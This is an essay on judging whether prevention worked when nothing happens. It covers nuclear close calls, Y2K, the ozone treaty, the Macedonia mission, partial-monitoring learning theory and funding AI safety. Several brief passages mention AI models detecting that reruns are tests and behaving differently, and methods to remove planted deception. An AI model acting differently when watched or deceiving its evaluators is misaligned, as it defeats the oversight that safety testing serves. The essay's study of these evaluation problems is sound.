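### Nuclear close calls

Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) studies three nuclear scares. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and later that year NATO held a nuclear exercise called Able Archer. In 1995 the launch of a Norwegian research rocket caused alarm in Russia. None led to a nuclear launch. The safeguards may have worked, since each country had procedures to prevent an accidental war, or the world may have been lucky in who was on duty and how they reacted.

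Accidents with the weapons themselves can be read in the same two ways. When an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, its two nuclear bombs fell to the ground without a nuclear explosion. Dan Drollette, executive editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, as saying in 1963 that an explosion had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance". An engineer could answer that the bombs had safety devices and that at least one of those devices worked.

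A few near misses can't settle how reliable a last safeguard is. Suppose that three false alarms reached a country's last safeguard, and it held each time. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time would hold all three times with 97% probability, and one that fails 50% of the time would do so with 12.5% probability. The record is therefore about eight times as likely with the first safeguard as with the second. But a safeguard that fails 20% of the time would still hold all three times with 51% probability, so the record gives little reason to rule it out. If such alarms came once a decade, that safeguard would allow a war in about 2% of years.

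To tell skill from luck, we need to know how often the last safeguard would hold if the same thing happened again. For a bomb, engineers can put many copies of its safety switch through the same shock. If one in a thousand fails, we can credit the design, but if one in three fails, the bomb's survival was luck. For a false alarm, researchers could show the same signals to many officers in that job and count how many would report an attack. The officers' responses are weaker evidence than the switch tests, because an officer who knows it is an exercise may decide differently.

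It would also help to know how many alarms people dismissed before they reached the last safeguard. If three of 1,000 false alarms reached it, the earlier safeguards caught nearly all of them, but if three of four did, the earlier safeguards caught only one. Outsiders can't make this count because, as Chatham House complains, nuclear-armed states keep past incidents secret and governments often play down the accidents they do disclose. The secrecy also makes it harder for the organisations themselves to learn. A funder could pay historians to get such records declassified, which would produce results within a few years.

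AI developers could find out whether luck prevented a disaster in a particular incident by running copies of the same model through copies of that incident many times, which nuclear historians cannot do. If the safeguards held in all of 1,000 reruns, the chance of their failing in those conditions would be below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That result would apply only to that model and those safeguards, and the model might detect that the reruns are tests and behave differently.

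## Can anyone be credited when nothing happens?

An AI developer could rerun an incident a thousand times to learn whether safeguards or luck prevented a disaster. People who try to prevent epidemics or wars can't rerun events, and when they succeed, nothing happens, so others may conclude that there was never much to prevent. Writers on disasters call this the preparedness paradox.

In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that the more people believe a warning beforehand, the less credit they give it afterwards. In the 1980s, for example, people warned of a disaster from ozone loss and skin cancer. It never came, partly because governments signed a treaty to prevent it, but one of Tabarrok's critics had cited the warnings as an exaggeration.

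An uneventful day can also take constant work. In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event", with air traffic control as one of his examples. Controllers change planes' heights and headings all day to prevent collisions, but to an outsider the day looks the same as one when no planes came near each other.

We can calculate how much a non-event should change our beliefs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a predicted epidemic is a real threat. If it is, an unprepared country has a 10% chance of escaping and a prepared country has a 90% chance. If it isn't, every country escapes. People in a prepared country that escapes should lower their estimate that the threat was real from 50% to 47%. Anyone who forgets about the preparations will lower it to 9%. But the officials who ran the preparations can't treat the escape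 as proof that they succeeded, because an escape was slightly more likely if the threat was never real.

Politicians may have little reason to fund disaster prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, even though $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of damage. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes newer research that disputes this. The researchers surveyed 3,000 people, of whom 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, and found that people also vote for candidates who favour prevention. Both findings could be right, since voters who support a candidate for promising a flood wall won't see the flood it later prevents.

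Evaluators can sometimes estimate what prevention achieved. The accuracy of their estimates depends on how common the bad event is and how well people understand its causes.

### Violent crime in Philadelphia

When the bad event is common, evaluators can compare places that received protection with similar places that didn't. In 2009 Philadelphia's police had enough new officers to patrol 60 small areas on foot. For *The Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment* (2011), Ratcliffe, Taniguchi and colleagues ranked 120 violent hot spots by recent crime, paired each with its neighbour in the ranking, and randomly chose one of each pair for 12 weeks of patrols.

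| | Violent crimes in the three months before | Violent crimes during the patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 60 areas with patrols | 359 | 306 |
| 60 areas without patrols | 296 | 327 |

Violence rose by about a tenth in the areas without patrols. If it had risen as much in the patrolled areas, they would have had about 397 violent crimes instead of 306, so the patrols appear to have prevented 91 crimes there, a 23% reduction. Some crime seems to have moved to nearby streets, and after allowing for this, Ratcliffe and colleagues credit the patrols with preventing 53 violent crimes. The police can claim credit for that total even though nobody can say who the victims would have been.

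The 23% result is less solid than it looks. The patrolled areas happened to start out more violent, and unusually violent places tend to calm down anyway. After adjusting for this, Ratcliffe and colleagues found that the average effect across all 60 areas was no longer statistically significant. The patrols had a detectable effect only in the most violent 40% of areas. An area with 11 violent crimes in the earlier three months could then expect about ten without patrols and about six with them.

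CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates such programmes, notes that the effect faded once the officers left, which is further evidence that the patrols had worked. Removing a safeguard to see whether the harm returns is a useful test, but only for harms that people can tolerate.

### The ozone layer without a treaty

Researchers couldn't compare planets with and without the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But they understood the chemistry well enough to simulate a world without the treaty. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) used a computer model that combines chemistry, sunlight and the movement of air. In the simulation, production of the chemicals grew by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years.

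In this simulated world, 17% of the ozone present in 1980 is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn has more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes.

The simulation also shows why a long safe period can mislead. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stays steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero by 2058, as cooling sets off the same reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Someone who measured ozone only there could have reported decades of steady levels just before the collapse.

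There is good reason to trust the central result, because laboratory measurements and observations of the atmosphere had firmly established that these chemicals destroy ozone. But All-geo's *It’s official* points out that the model leaves out how the extra CFCs, which are also greenhouse gases, would have warmed the sea surface.

The 3% growth rate is harder to defend, because what companies and governments would have done can't be tested in a laboratory. Without the treaty, governments might have acted ten years later, once the damage was worse. The simulation compares the real world with one where nobody ever regulates the chemicals, so it probably overstates the treaty's effect. A funder who had paid for the negotiations could claim credit for only part of the difference between those two worlds.

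### The war that didn't come to Macedonia

Nobody has a model like this for war. In January 1993, United Nations (UN) peacekeepers arrived in Macedonia, which had recently left Yugoslavia. Peace Magazine's *Preventive Action in Macedonia* calls this the first solely preventive mission in the UN's history. Macedonia's leaders feared that the war in Bosnia would spread, that unrest in Kosovo would worsen, and that tensions between Macedonians and the country's ethnic Albanians would turn violent. The troops monitored the borders until February 1999, when China vetoed the mission's renewal and it ended. No war broke out in Macedonia while they were there.

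Calling the mission a success means claiming that war was likely without it. Some evidence supports this. Ethnic Albanians had voted for autonomy and the government had dismissed the result. The Better Evidence Project writes that similar events had preceded every other conflict in the former Yugoslavia. But there were only a handful of those conflicts, and they were all part of the same break-up.

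Even if war was likely, people other than the troops may have prevented it. Max van der Stoel, a European envoy for national minorities, made 11 fact-finding visits, urged the government to introduce teaching in Albanian, and mediated between the two sides. *States of Conflict*, by the British think tank IPPR, credits the sustained work of international actors in general with helping to prevent a long war. That claim is easier to defend than one that credits the troops alone, but a funder can't use it to decide which part of the work to pay for again.

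In 2001, two years after the troops left, ethnic Albanian rebels fought government forces. The troops may have been preventing a war, or the outsiders may have dealt with the immediate dangers but left the underlying quarrel to get worse. The 1999 war in neighbouring Kosovo may also have created a new danger that neither explanation includes.

Suppose two analysts agree that the mission halved the chance of war between 1993 and 1999. One thinks the chance would have been 60% without it, so the mission prevented 0.3 wars on average. The other thinks it would have been 10%, so the mission prevented 0.05. Peace was 70% likely on the first view and 95% likely on the second, so six peaceful years favour the second view by a factor of only about 1.4.

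Process tracing is also harder when nothing happened, because an evaluator has no event to work back from. The best evidence would be a record of someone who planned an attack and dropped it because of the troops. More cases would help too, but the UN hasn't repeated this kind of mission in the decades since.

### The year-2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s, experts warned that computers around the world might fail at midnight on December 31, 1999. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives estimates of about $100 billion for US spending on preparations and $500 billion for spending worldwide.

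The date passed with no serious disruption, but some Medicare payments arrived late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage, and an American spy satellite system was degraded. The list of faults is uncertain. *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (Goodwin, 2000) reported that safety systems had failed at ten nuclear power stations, while the Senate committee mentions problems at only one nuclear plant, none of them related to safety.

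The economist John Quiggin argued in 1999 that the danger from the Y2K bug was exaggerated. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concludes that most of the money spent on it was wasted, and that organisations should have fixed only their most critical systems in advance and the rest when they failed. His main evidence is that those who prepared little also escaped. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Some official and private bodies warned travellers to stay away. Yet Italy had no notable trouble, and neither did most small American firms that had done nothing.

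That provides a comparison group, which prevention usually lacks, but an imperfect one, because governments and firms chose for themselves how much to prepare and outsiders knew little about what they had done. Sceptics pointed out that Italy's government had spent only £1.6 million. Goodwin cites the consultancy Gartner as saying that this covered only the running costs of a coordination office, and that Italian businesses and government departments had spent billions.

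The Senate committee suggests other reasons why countries that started late did well. They made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, using tools and lessons from countries that had started earlier. Multinational companies fixed their own sites and pressed host countries to prepare. Some organisations turned their clocks back, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby.

Defenders of the spending added that the United States was more computerised. Quiggin answers that this may explain why very poor countries escaped trouble, but not why Italy did, and that countries with older systems should have had more trouble. He also says that if copying others' repairs worked so well, Australia should have waited and done the same. That is a fair point about Australia, but someone had to make the first repairs for others to copy.

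Missing reports make the comparison even less reliable. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries told an international centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that people abroad were simply embarrassed, Deseret News reported.

Better evidence about the danger came from tests made before 1 January 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machines such as lifts to fail. By the end of 1999, testing reduced the estimate to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Quiggin also notes that many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. Gartner had predicted that 35% of all failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical failure in 1999. This is weaker evidence than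 the chip tests, because firms may already have repaired the systems that would have failed first.

The predictions of collapse were almost certainly wrong, since countries with few repairs didn't collapse. It is much harder to say how much of the $500 billion was wasted. Repairing large old systems could easily have been worth the cost. Bob Hammersley, an IT manager at the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, told Goodwin that its tills would have stopped without the repairs, though he had an obvious reason to defend the work. Checking every fax machine and lift was probably a poor use of money.

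Governments could have learned much more by copying 300 randomly chosen programs before the repairs and running the copies with their clocks set forward. If no copy had failed seriously, officials could have been 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such programs would. But Quiggin found no serious evaluation of the spending in Australia or the United States, and in 2009 Slate wrote that no government, private or academic body had looked into the spending since the Senate committee's report. Part of the reason, according to Quiggin, is that managers who overspent ran little risk of blame, because they could always credit a quiet New Year to the repairs.

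### Where AI fits

Funders trying to prevent extinction caused by AI are in a worse position than evaluators of the Macedonian mission, who could look at other countries where war did break out. They have only one world to observe, and nobody has a tested model of how AI would cause extinction. Some smaller parts of the problem can be studied with better methods.

| Method | What it needs | Where it could work for AI |
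|---|---|---|
| Compare groups | Many similar cases, some without the safeguard | Fraud and other common misuse by individuals, and routine security breaches |
| Simulate a world without the safeguard | A tested model of the hazard | The spread of an epidemic that someone started with AI's help |
| Argue from a single case | Records and informed witnesses | A narrow escape from losing control of an AI system |

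Even the disputed comparison with Italy couldn't be made for extinction. A country that did nothing about the year-2000 problem mainly risked its own computers, but an AI that killed everyone would kill people in the countries that had prepared too. AI also has no date after which everyone can agree that the danger has passed.

*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* describes two imaginary civilisations, one that deflects asteroids and one that ignores them. Each considers its policy successful for as long as it survives. Similarly, a century without catastrophe would seem to vindicate both those who funded AI safety and those who thought it a waste.

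Misuse by individuals is much easier to study, because AI companies have millions of users. A company could introduce a new safeguard on randomly chosen accounts first and compare them with the rest. If the safeguard halves the share of accounts used for fraud, from 1% to 0.5%, the company needs about 4,700 accounts in each group to detect the drop. Detecting the same drop in annual extinction risk would take about 4,700 world-years in each group.

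The company would also have to count the fraud that moves elsewhere. In Philadelphia, crime moving to nearby streets cancelled about 40% of the apparent gain. Someone blocked by one AI company can open another account or switch to a model that anyone can download, so the fall in fraud on the protected accounts would be larger than the benefit to the public.

To test a new defence against security breaches, a company could build copies of its systems with and without it and pay skilled attackers to break into both. It could also check the results against real attempted intrusions. This would give a good estimate of how much the defence helps against methods the attackers know, but a much worse estimate of how much it helps against a new method or a government willing to spend years on the theft.

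An epidemic falls between the two. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections faster vaccines would prevent, using models they have checked against real outbreaks. They can't use such models to estimate how likely somebody is to start an epidemic. A trial of AI safeguards may not help with that estimate either, since a million accounts might not include anyone who wants to build a biological weapon.

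## Does exploration pay when the outcome is hidden?

A company can learn how to reduce fraud by testing AI safeguards, but nobody will see whether the safeguards made extinction less likely. Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn something that will help with later choices. A sceptic could argue that a funder has no reason to explore by trying two approaches if the outcome of both stays hidden, because the funder will learn nothing.

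Mathematicians have studied such problems since 1999 under the name partial monitoring. Their results show that the sceptic's claim is too strong, but that exploration can be useless.

### Learning without seeing the loss

In partial monitoring, a learner chooses from the same actions each round, and the world produces an outcome that the learner can't see. The action and outcome together determine a loss, which stays hidden, and a signal, which the learner observes. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) measures success by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss from repeating the single action that was best in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best action.

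Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, give the example of a spam filter that can label an email "spam", "not spam" or "don't know". Only the third choice reveals whether the email was spam, but it incurs a loss. The size of that loss determines how fast regret grows over T rounds.

| Type of game | Growth of regret | When the spam filter is in this position |
|---|---|---|
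| Trivial | Zero | Asking is free |
| Easy | √T | Asking costs at most half as much as a mistake |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | Asking costs more than half as much as a mistake |
| Hopeless | T | The filter can't ask |

Bartók and colleagues showed that almost every game with a limited number of actions and outcomes belongs to one of these four types. Lattimore and Szepesvári covered the remaining games and corrected errors in earlier proofs.

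Whether a game is easy, hard or hopeless depends on which signals let the learner compare two actions. In an easy game, the learner can compare close rivals without choosing anything clearly worse, a condition called local observability. For example, a filter with no idea about an email would guess wrong half the time, so asking is no worse than guessing if its penalty is half that of a mistake. A hard game meets only a weaker condition, global observability, in which the learner must sometimes choose an action it knows to be worse in order to compare the rivals. A hopeless game lacks even global observability, because no combination of signals separates the good actions from the bad ones.

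Exploration is still worthwhile in a hard game if there are enough rounds. Suppose asking a question is as bad as making a mistake, and that after m questions the filter misclassifies a fraction 1/√m of the remaining emails.

| Emails | Questions | Later mistakes | Total cost | Cost of tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 117 | 181 | 500 |
| 8,000 | 256 | 484 | 740 | 4,000 |

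The total loss grows as T^(2/3), so it only quadruples with eight times as many emails. The filter gets no feedback on its later labels, but the answers to its earlier questions make most of them right.

A learner that never explores can also miss useful information. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that answers questions with either a cheap AI model or an expensive one. If the service always sends the cheap model's answer, it will never learn how often that model is wrong.

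### How a learner can see a lot and still be stuck

Bartók and colleagues also give a game that is hopeless even though the learner can recognise the first four of its six possible outcomes. The fifth and sixth give the same signal. Across the six outcomes, the first action's losses are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the second action's are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Suppose the first outcome occurs in 40% of rounds and the ambiguous signal appears in the other 60%. If the ambiguous rounds are all the fifth outcome, the first action has an average loss of 3.4 and the second 3.6. If they are all the sixth, the average losses are 4.0 and 3.0. The better action differs between the two cases, but the learner sees the same signals in both, however long it plays.

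A funder could similarly know exactly how many papers its grantees published and how many bills they helped pass. If years when the risk fell look the same as years when it rose, those counts may not help the funder choose between two grants.

### What a test result can teach a funder

Suppose a funder gives a research agenda a 0.2 chance of lowering extinction risk. A test of the agenda's methods has a 0.7 chance of a good result if the agenda lowers the risk and a 0.4 chance if it doesn't. After one good result, Bayes' rule gives:

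(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.14 / 0.46 ≈ 0.30

If the chance of a good result is 0.7 either way, the funder's belief stays at 0.2 however often it repeats the test. A more realistic funder is unsure which of these descriptions is right. The last column below shows what happens if it starts by giving each description a 50% chance. The tests are independent.

| Results | If the test tracks the risk | If it doesn't | If the funder is unsure |
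|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One good result | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 7 good results out of 10 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 14 good results out of 20 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

If good results keep coming at this rate, the unsure funder's belief that the agenda works will never rise much above a third. Twenty results nearly rule out the possibility that the test tracks the risk and the agenda fails. But they don't show whether the agenda is good or the test just gives good results 70% of the time, whether or not the agenda works. The funder's confidence that the test tracks the risk falls from 50% to 18%, because a test that tracked it would probably have given worse results.

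So exploration can be worthwhile, but only if an argument links the signals we can observe to the risk. The 0.7 and 0.4 might come from the argument that a method that removes planted deception from a model will also remove deception that arises on its own. Nobody has checked those two numbers against a record of which agendas lowered extinction risk, because no such record exists.

We can also calculate what a test is worth. Suppose spending the whole budget on the agenda would do 100 units of good if the agenda works, while spending it on a safer project would certainly do 25. Without a test, the agenda's expected value is 20 units, so the funder chooses the safer project. If the test tracks the risk, a good result raises the agenda's expected value to 30.4 and the funder switches. A good result has a 46% chance, so the funder expects 0.46 × 30.4 + 0.54 × 25, or 27.5 units, with the test.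 It should be willing to spend up to 9% of its budget on the test.

The unsure funder shouldn't pay anything for a single test, because even a good result would raise the agenda's value to only 24.1, and the funder would still choose the safer project.

### Rewards that are only sometimes visible

Partial monitoring treats rounds as separate, but one grant can change which options a funder has later. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI agent whose actions affect its future situation and that sees its rewards only some of the time. The paper's example is a household robot that gets good marks for cleaning dishes and bad marks for spilling water, but only if the owner is home or a sensor is working. A spill is just as bad when nobody sees it. The robot may have to seek out marks, and it may have to give something up to get them.

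Parisi and colleagues compared ways of handling unseen rewards in a small grid, where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares. In one version, the agent could give up 0.2 points to see its reward for a move. An agent that counted unseen rewards as zero walked over the penalty squares without ever checking. A funder who treats every unreviewed grant as harmless makes the same mistake. An agent that ignored moves with unseen rewards found a safe route but kept giving up points to see rewards it no longer needed to check. The best agent used the rewards it had seen to predict the unseen ones, then stopped checking.

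Predicting the missing marks works only if the visible cases resemble the hidden ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a robot in a simulated room to water plants, with marks only in the left half. It learned to water plants properly in both halves. When they added cacti to the right half, with a hidden penalty for watering them, the robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants because it never saw a mark from which it could learn not to.

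Another experiment used 500 models trained to predict the marks, and the robot favoured actions that did well even on pessimistic predictions. It watered some unfamiliar plants about a fifth as often but kept watering the familiar ones. A funder could copy this by being more careful where its advisers disagree, but that won't help if they all share the same mistake.

Some rewards may never be visible, whatever the agent does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with three paths. One leads to a snake, one leads to gold, and the third leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never see which. An optimistic agent would keep taking the third path forever, because its uncertainty about the result never shrinks. The paper's algorithm tries it enough times to conclude that the result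 is hidden, then assumes the worst and takes the gold.

Assuming the worst about hidden results doesn't settle which option to choose if every option has a hidden part. The rule works for the gold because the gold is fully visible. A funder who followed it would buy mosquito nets rather than fund AI safety. But choosing nets has a hidden part too, because it leaves the risk from AI unchanged and nobody can see how large that risk is.

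### Where the theorems fit funding poorly

The theorems describe how regret grows over many rounds, but funders have few. A foundation might make 50 large grants in a field, and over 50 rounds in the spam example, asking questions was barely better than tossing a coin.

The learner in Bartók and colleagues' games also knows from the start what loss and what signal each action would produce under each outcome, while a funder has to guess both.

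The best action can also change over time, but regret compares the learner only with the best single action, which may not be very good. Suppose one agenda is the right choice for the first five years and another for the next five. If no other fixed choice would have done better, a funder who backs the first for all ten years has no regret, even though it was wrong half the time. In the harder version of the game, an opponent can choose any sequence of outcomes but can't respond to the learner's actions, whereas grants change the field that later grants go to.

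Irreversible loss is the most serious mismatch with ordinary learning theory, which allows any number of mistakes as long as the average loss falls. At an average 0.1% chance of catastrophe per decision, the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one is only about 37%.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) try to maximise the chance that a learner avoids catastrophe across all its decisions. The learner never sees how risky an action was, but it can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. However, such a learner can do almost as well as the mentor if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn and advice for one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

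Those conditions are hard to meet when the risk is extinction. A funder can ask experts, but the experts haven't seen which actions prevent extinction either, and advice about today's AI systems may not be safe to apply to later ones. Even when the conditions hold, the learner is only guaranteed to end up about as safe as its mentor.

### The dispute over funding forecasting

Funders who explore also need to know when to stop. In 2026 a forecaster who once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that funders should stop paying for forecasting. The forecaster estimated that donors in the effective altruism community had spent nearly $100 million on it. Hits-based giving might have justified the first few grants, but it also requires funders to drop projects that don't succeed.

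The critic wanted tangible results from forecasting. Animal welfare campaigners could point to cage-free hens, malaria charities to lives saved, and AI policy groups to bills that had passed or nearly passed. But the critic knew of almost no case in which forecasts had demonstrably improved decisions, and suspected that forecasting was still funded because it is fun and had become part of the community's culture.

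Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that forecasts had informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models and had reached senior American national security officials. In an example that outsiders can partly check, he said the institute's tournament had helped prompt Coefficient Giving to call for better AI benchmarks, because participants expected AI to master most existing ones within a few years. He pointed to citations in major reports and newspapers, and said that think tanks were a fairer comparison than malaria charities. But he wrote that the impact was far from what he had hoped for, and that he was uncertain whether future work would achieve enough.

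Much of Rosenberg's evidence is confidential, though he said that funders had seen it. This weakens the critic's argument from the lack of public successes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that forecasting is useful. If most successes stay secret, there might be a 40% chance of seeing a clear public success if forecasting is useful and a 10% chance of seeing an apparent one if it isn't. Finding none should then lower the probability that forecasting is useful only from 50% to 40%. If successes were usually public, so that a useful method had a 90% chance of showing one, finding none should lower it to 10%. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the private successes are real.

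But publishing everything would not have settled the dispute, because a full record of who read which forecast can't show whether the forecasts improved anyone's decisions. The critic was asking about that improvement, and Rosenberg's examples show only that people used the forecasts. Some readers thought the AI companies would have acted the same way without the institute. One worried that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made company policies worse.

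The critic's standard also has a gap, because an AI bill is only a milestone and doesn't show that risk fell. If a bill counts as a tangible result, Coefficient Giving's call for better benchmarks arguably should too. Most work on extinction risk, as well as forecasting, would fail a test that counted only a demonstrated fall in risk.

A foundation could settle part of the argument by giving forecasts to a random half of its grantmakers and checking whether they choose differently and whether their grants reach more milestones. A commenter involved in a platform for predicting the results of social science research knew of no randomised trials on the question but was working on one.

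### Paying for better signals

A funder should pay for a signal only if it can name in advance a result that would change its grant decision.

The funder who was unsure about its test would also gain more from checking the test than from repeating it. Suppose the funder pays researchers to find out whether models that do well on the test also behave better in ordinary use. If they do, and the funder becomes 90% confident that the test tracks the risk, the same 14 good results out of 20 would raise its belief in the agenda to 0.67 instead of 0.33. If they don't, it can stop paying for the test. The funder would still have to rely on argument to link better behaviour to a lower risk of extinction, as with any proxy that can't become a surrogate.

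### Deciding in advance when to stop

Funders could have avoided some of the dispute over forecasting by writing down at the start what would make them stop funding it. Without a standard set in advance, supporters can point to some success once the results are in, and critics can say it was too small.

A funder of a programme that supplies forecasts to grantmakers could commit to stopping unless the forecasts change at least three of the first 20 decisions. The grantmakers would record what they plan to do before they see a forecast and what they decide afterwards. If a useful programme would change 30% of decisions, the funder has about a 4% chance of ending it by mistake. If a useless one would change 5%, the funder has about an 8% chance of keeping it. A changed decision isn't necessarily a better one, so the funder should also check whether the revised grants meet their milestones more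 often.

The rule should specify how often the funder will apply it. If each yearly review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending a good programme, the chance over five reviews is 41%. Funders who expect most of their grants to fail need rules that tolerate especially long runs of failures, since such runs will often occur even when a programme is going as planned.

### Backing rival theories

Exploration is useless when no signal separates two theories, but a funder still has to decide how to divide its money. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore, 2022) discusses a game called matching pennies in the dark. The learner picks one of two sides, loses if the opponent picked the same one, and gets no feedback. By the usual measure this game is hopeless, because one side might have won every round, even though nobody could have known which. If we compare the learner with the best result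 that the signals allow, no game is hopeless. Here the best policy is to choose a side at random with equal probability, which guarantees an average loss of one half whatever the opponent does.

A funder has a stronger case for splitting its money between theories if each extra dollar does less good than the one before. Suppose exactly one of two theories about AI risk is right, and money spent on the right one does good equal to the square root of the amount in millions. A funder that has $100 million and considers them equally likely can split it evenly and be sure of √50, or about 7.1 units of good. If it puts everything on one theory, it gets 10 or nothing, which averages 5. If it is 80% confident in one theory, the best split is about $94 million to $6 million. Without diminishing returns, splitting protects against the worst case but doesn't increase the average.

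These figures assume that money spent on the wrong theory is wasted but does no harm. If it does do harm, a funder who backs both theories is certain to cause some. Grants can also work against each other. If a treaty is essential according to one theory but would drive research into secret military programmes according to the other, campaigns for and against it would partly cancel out. The funder would do better to pay for work that would help whichever theory is right, such as protecting advanced models from theft.
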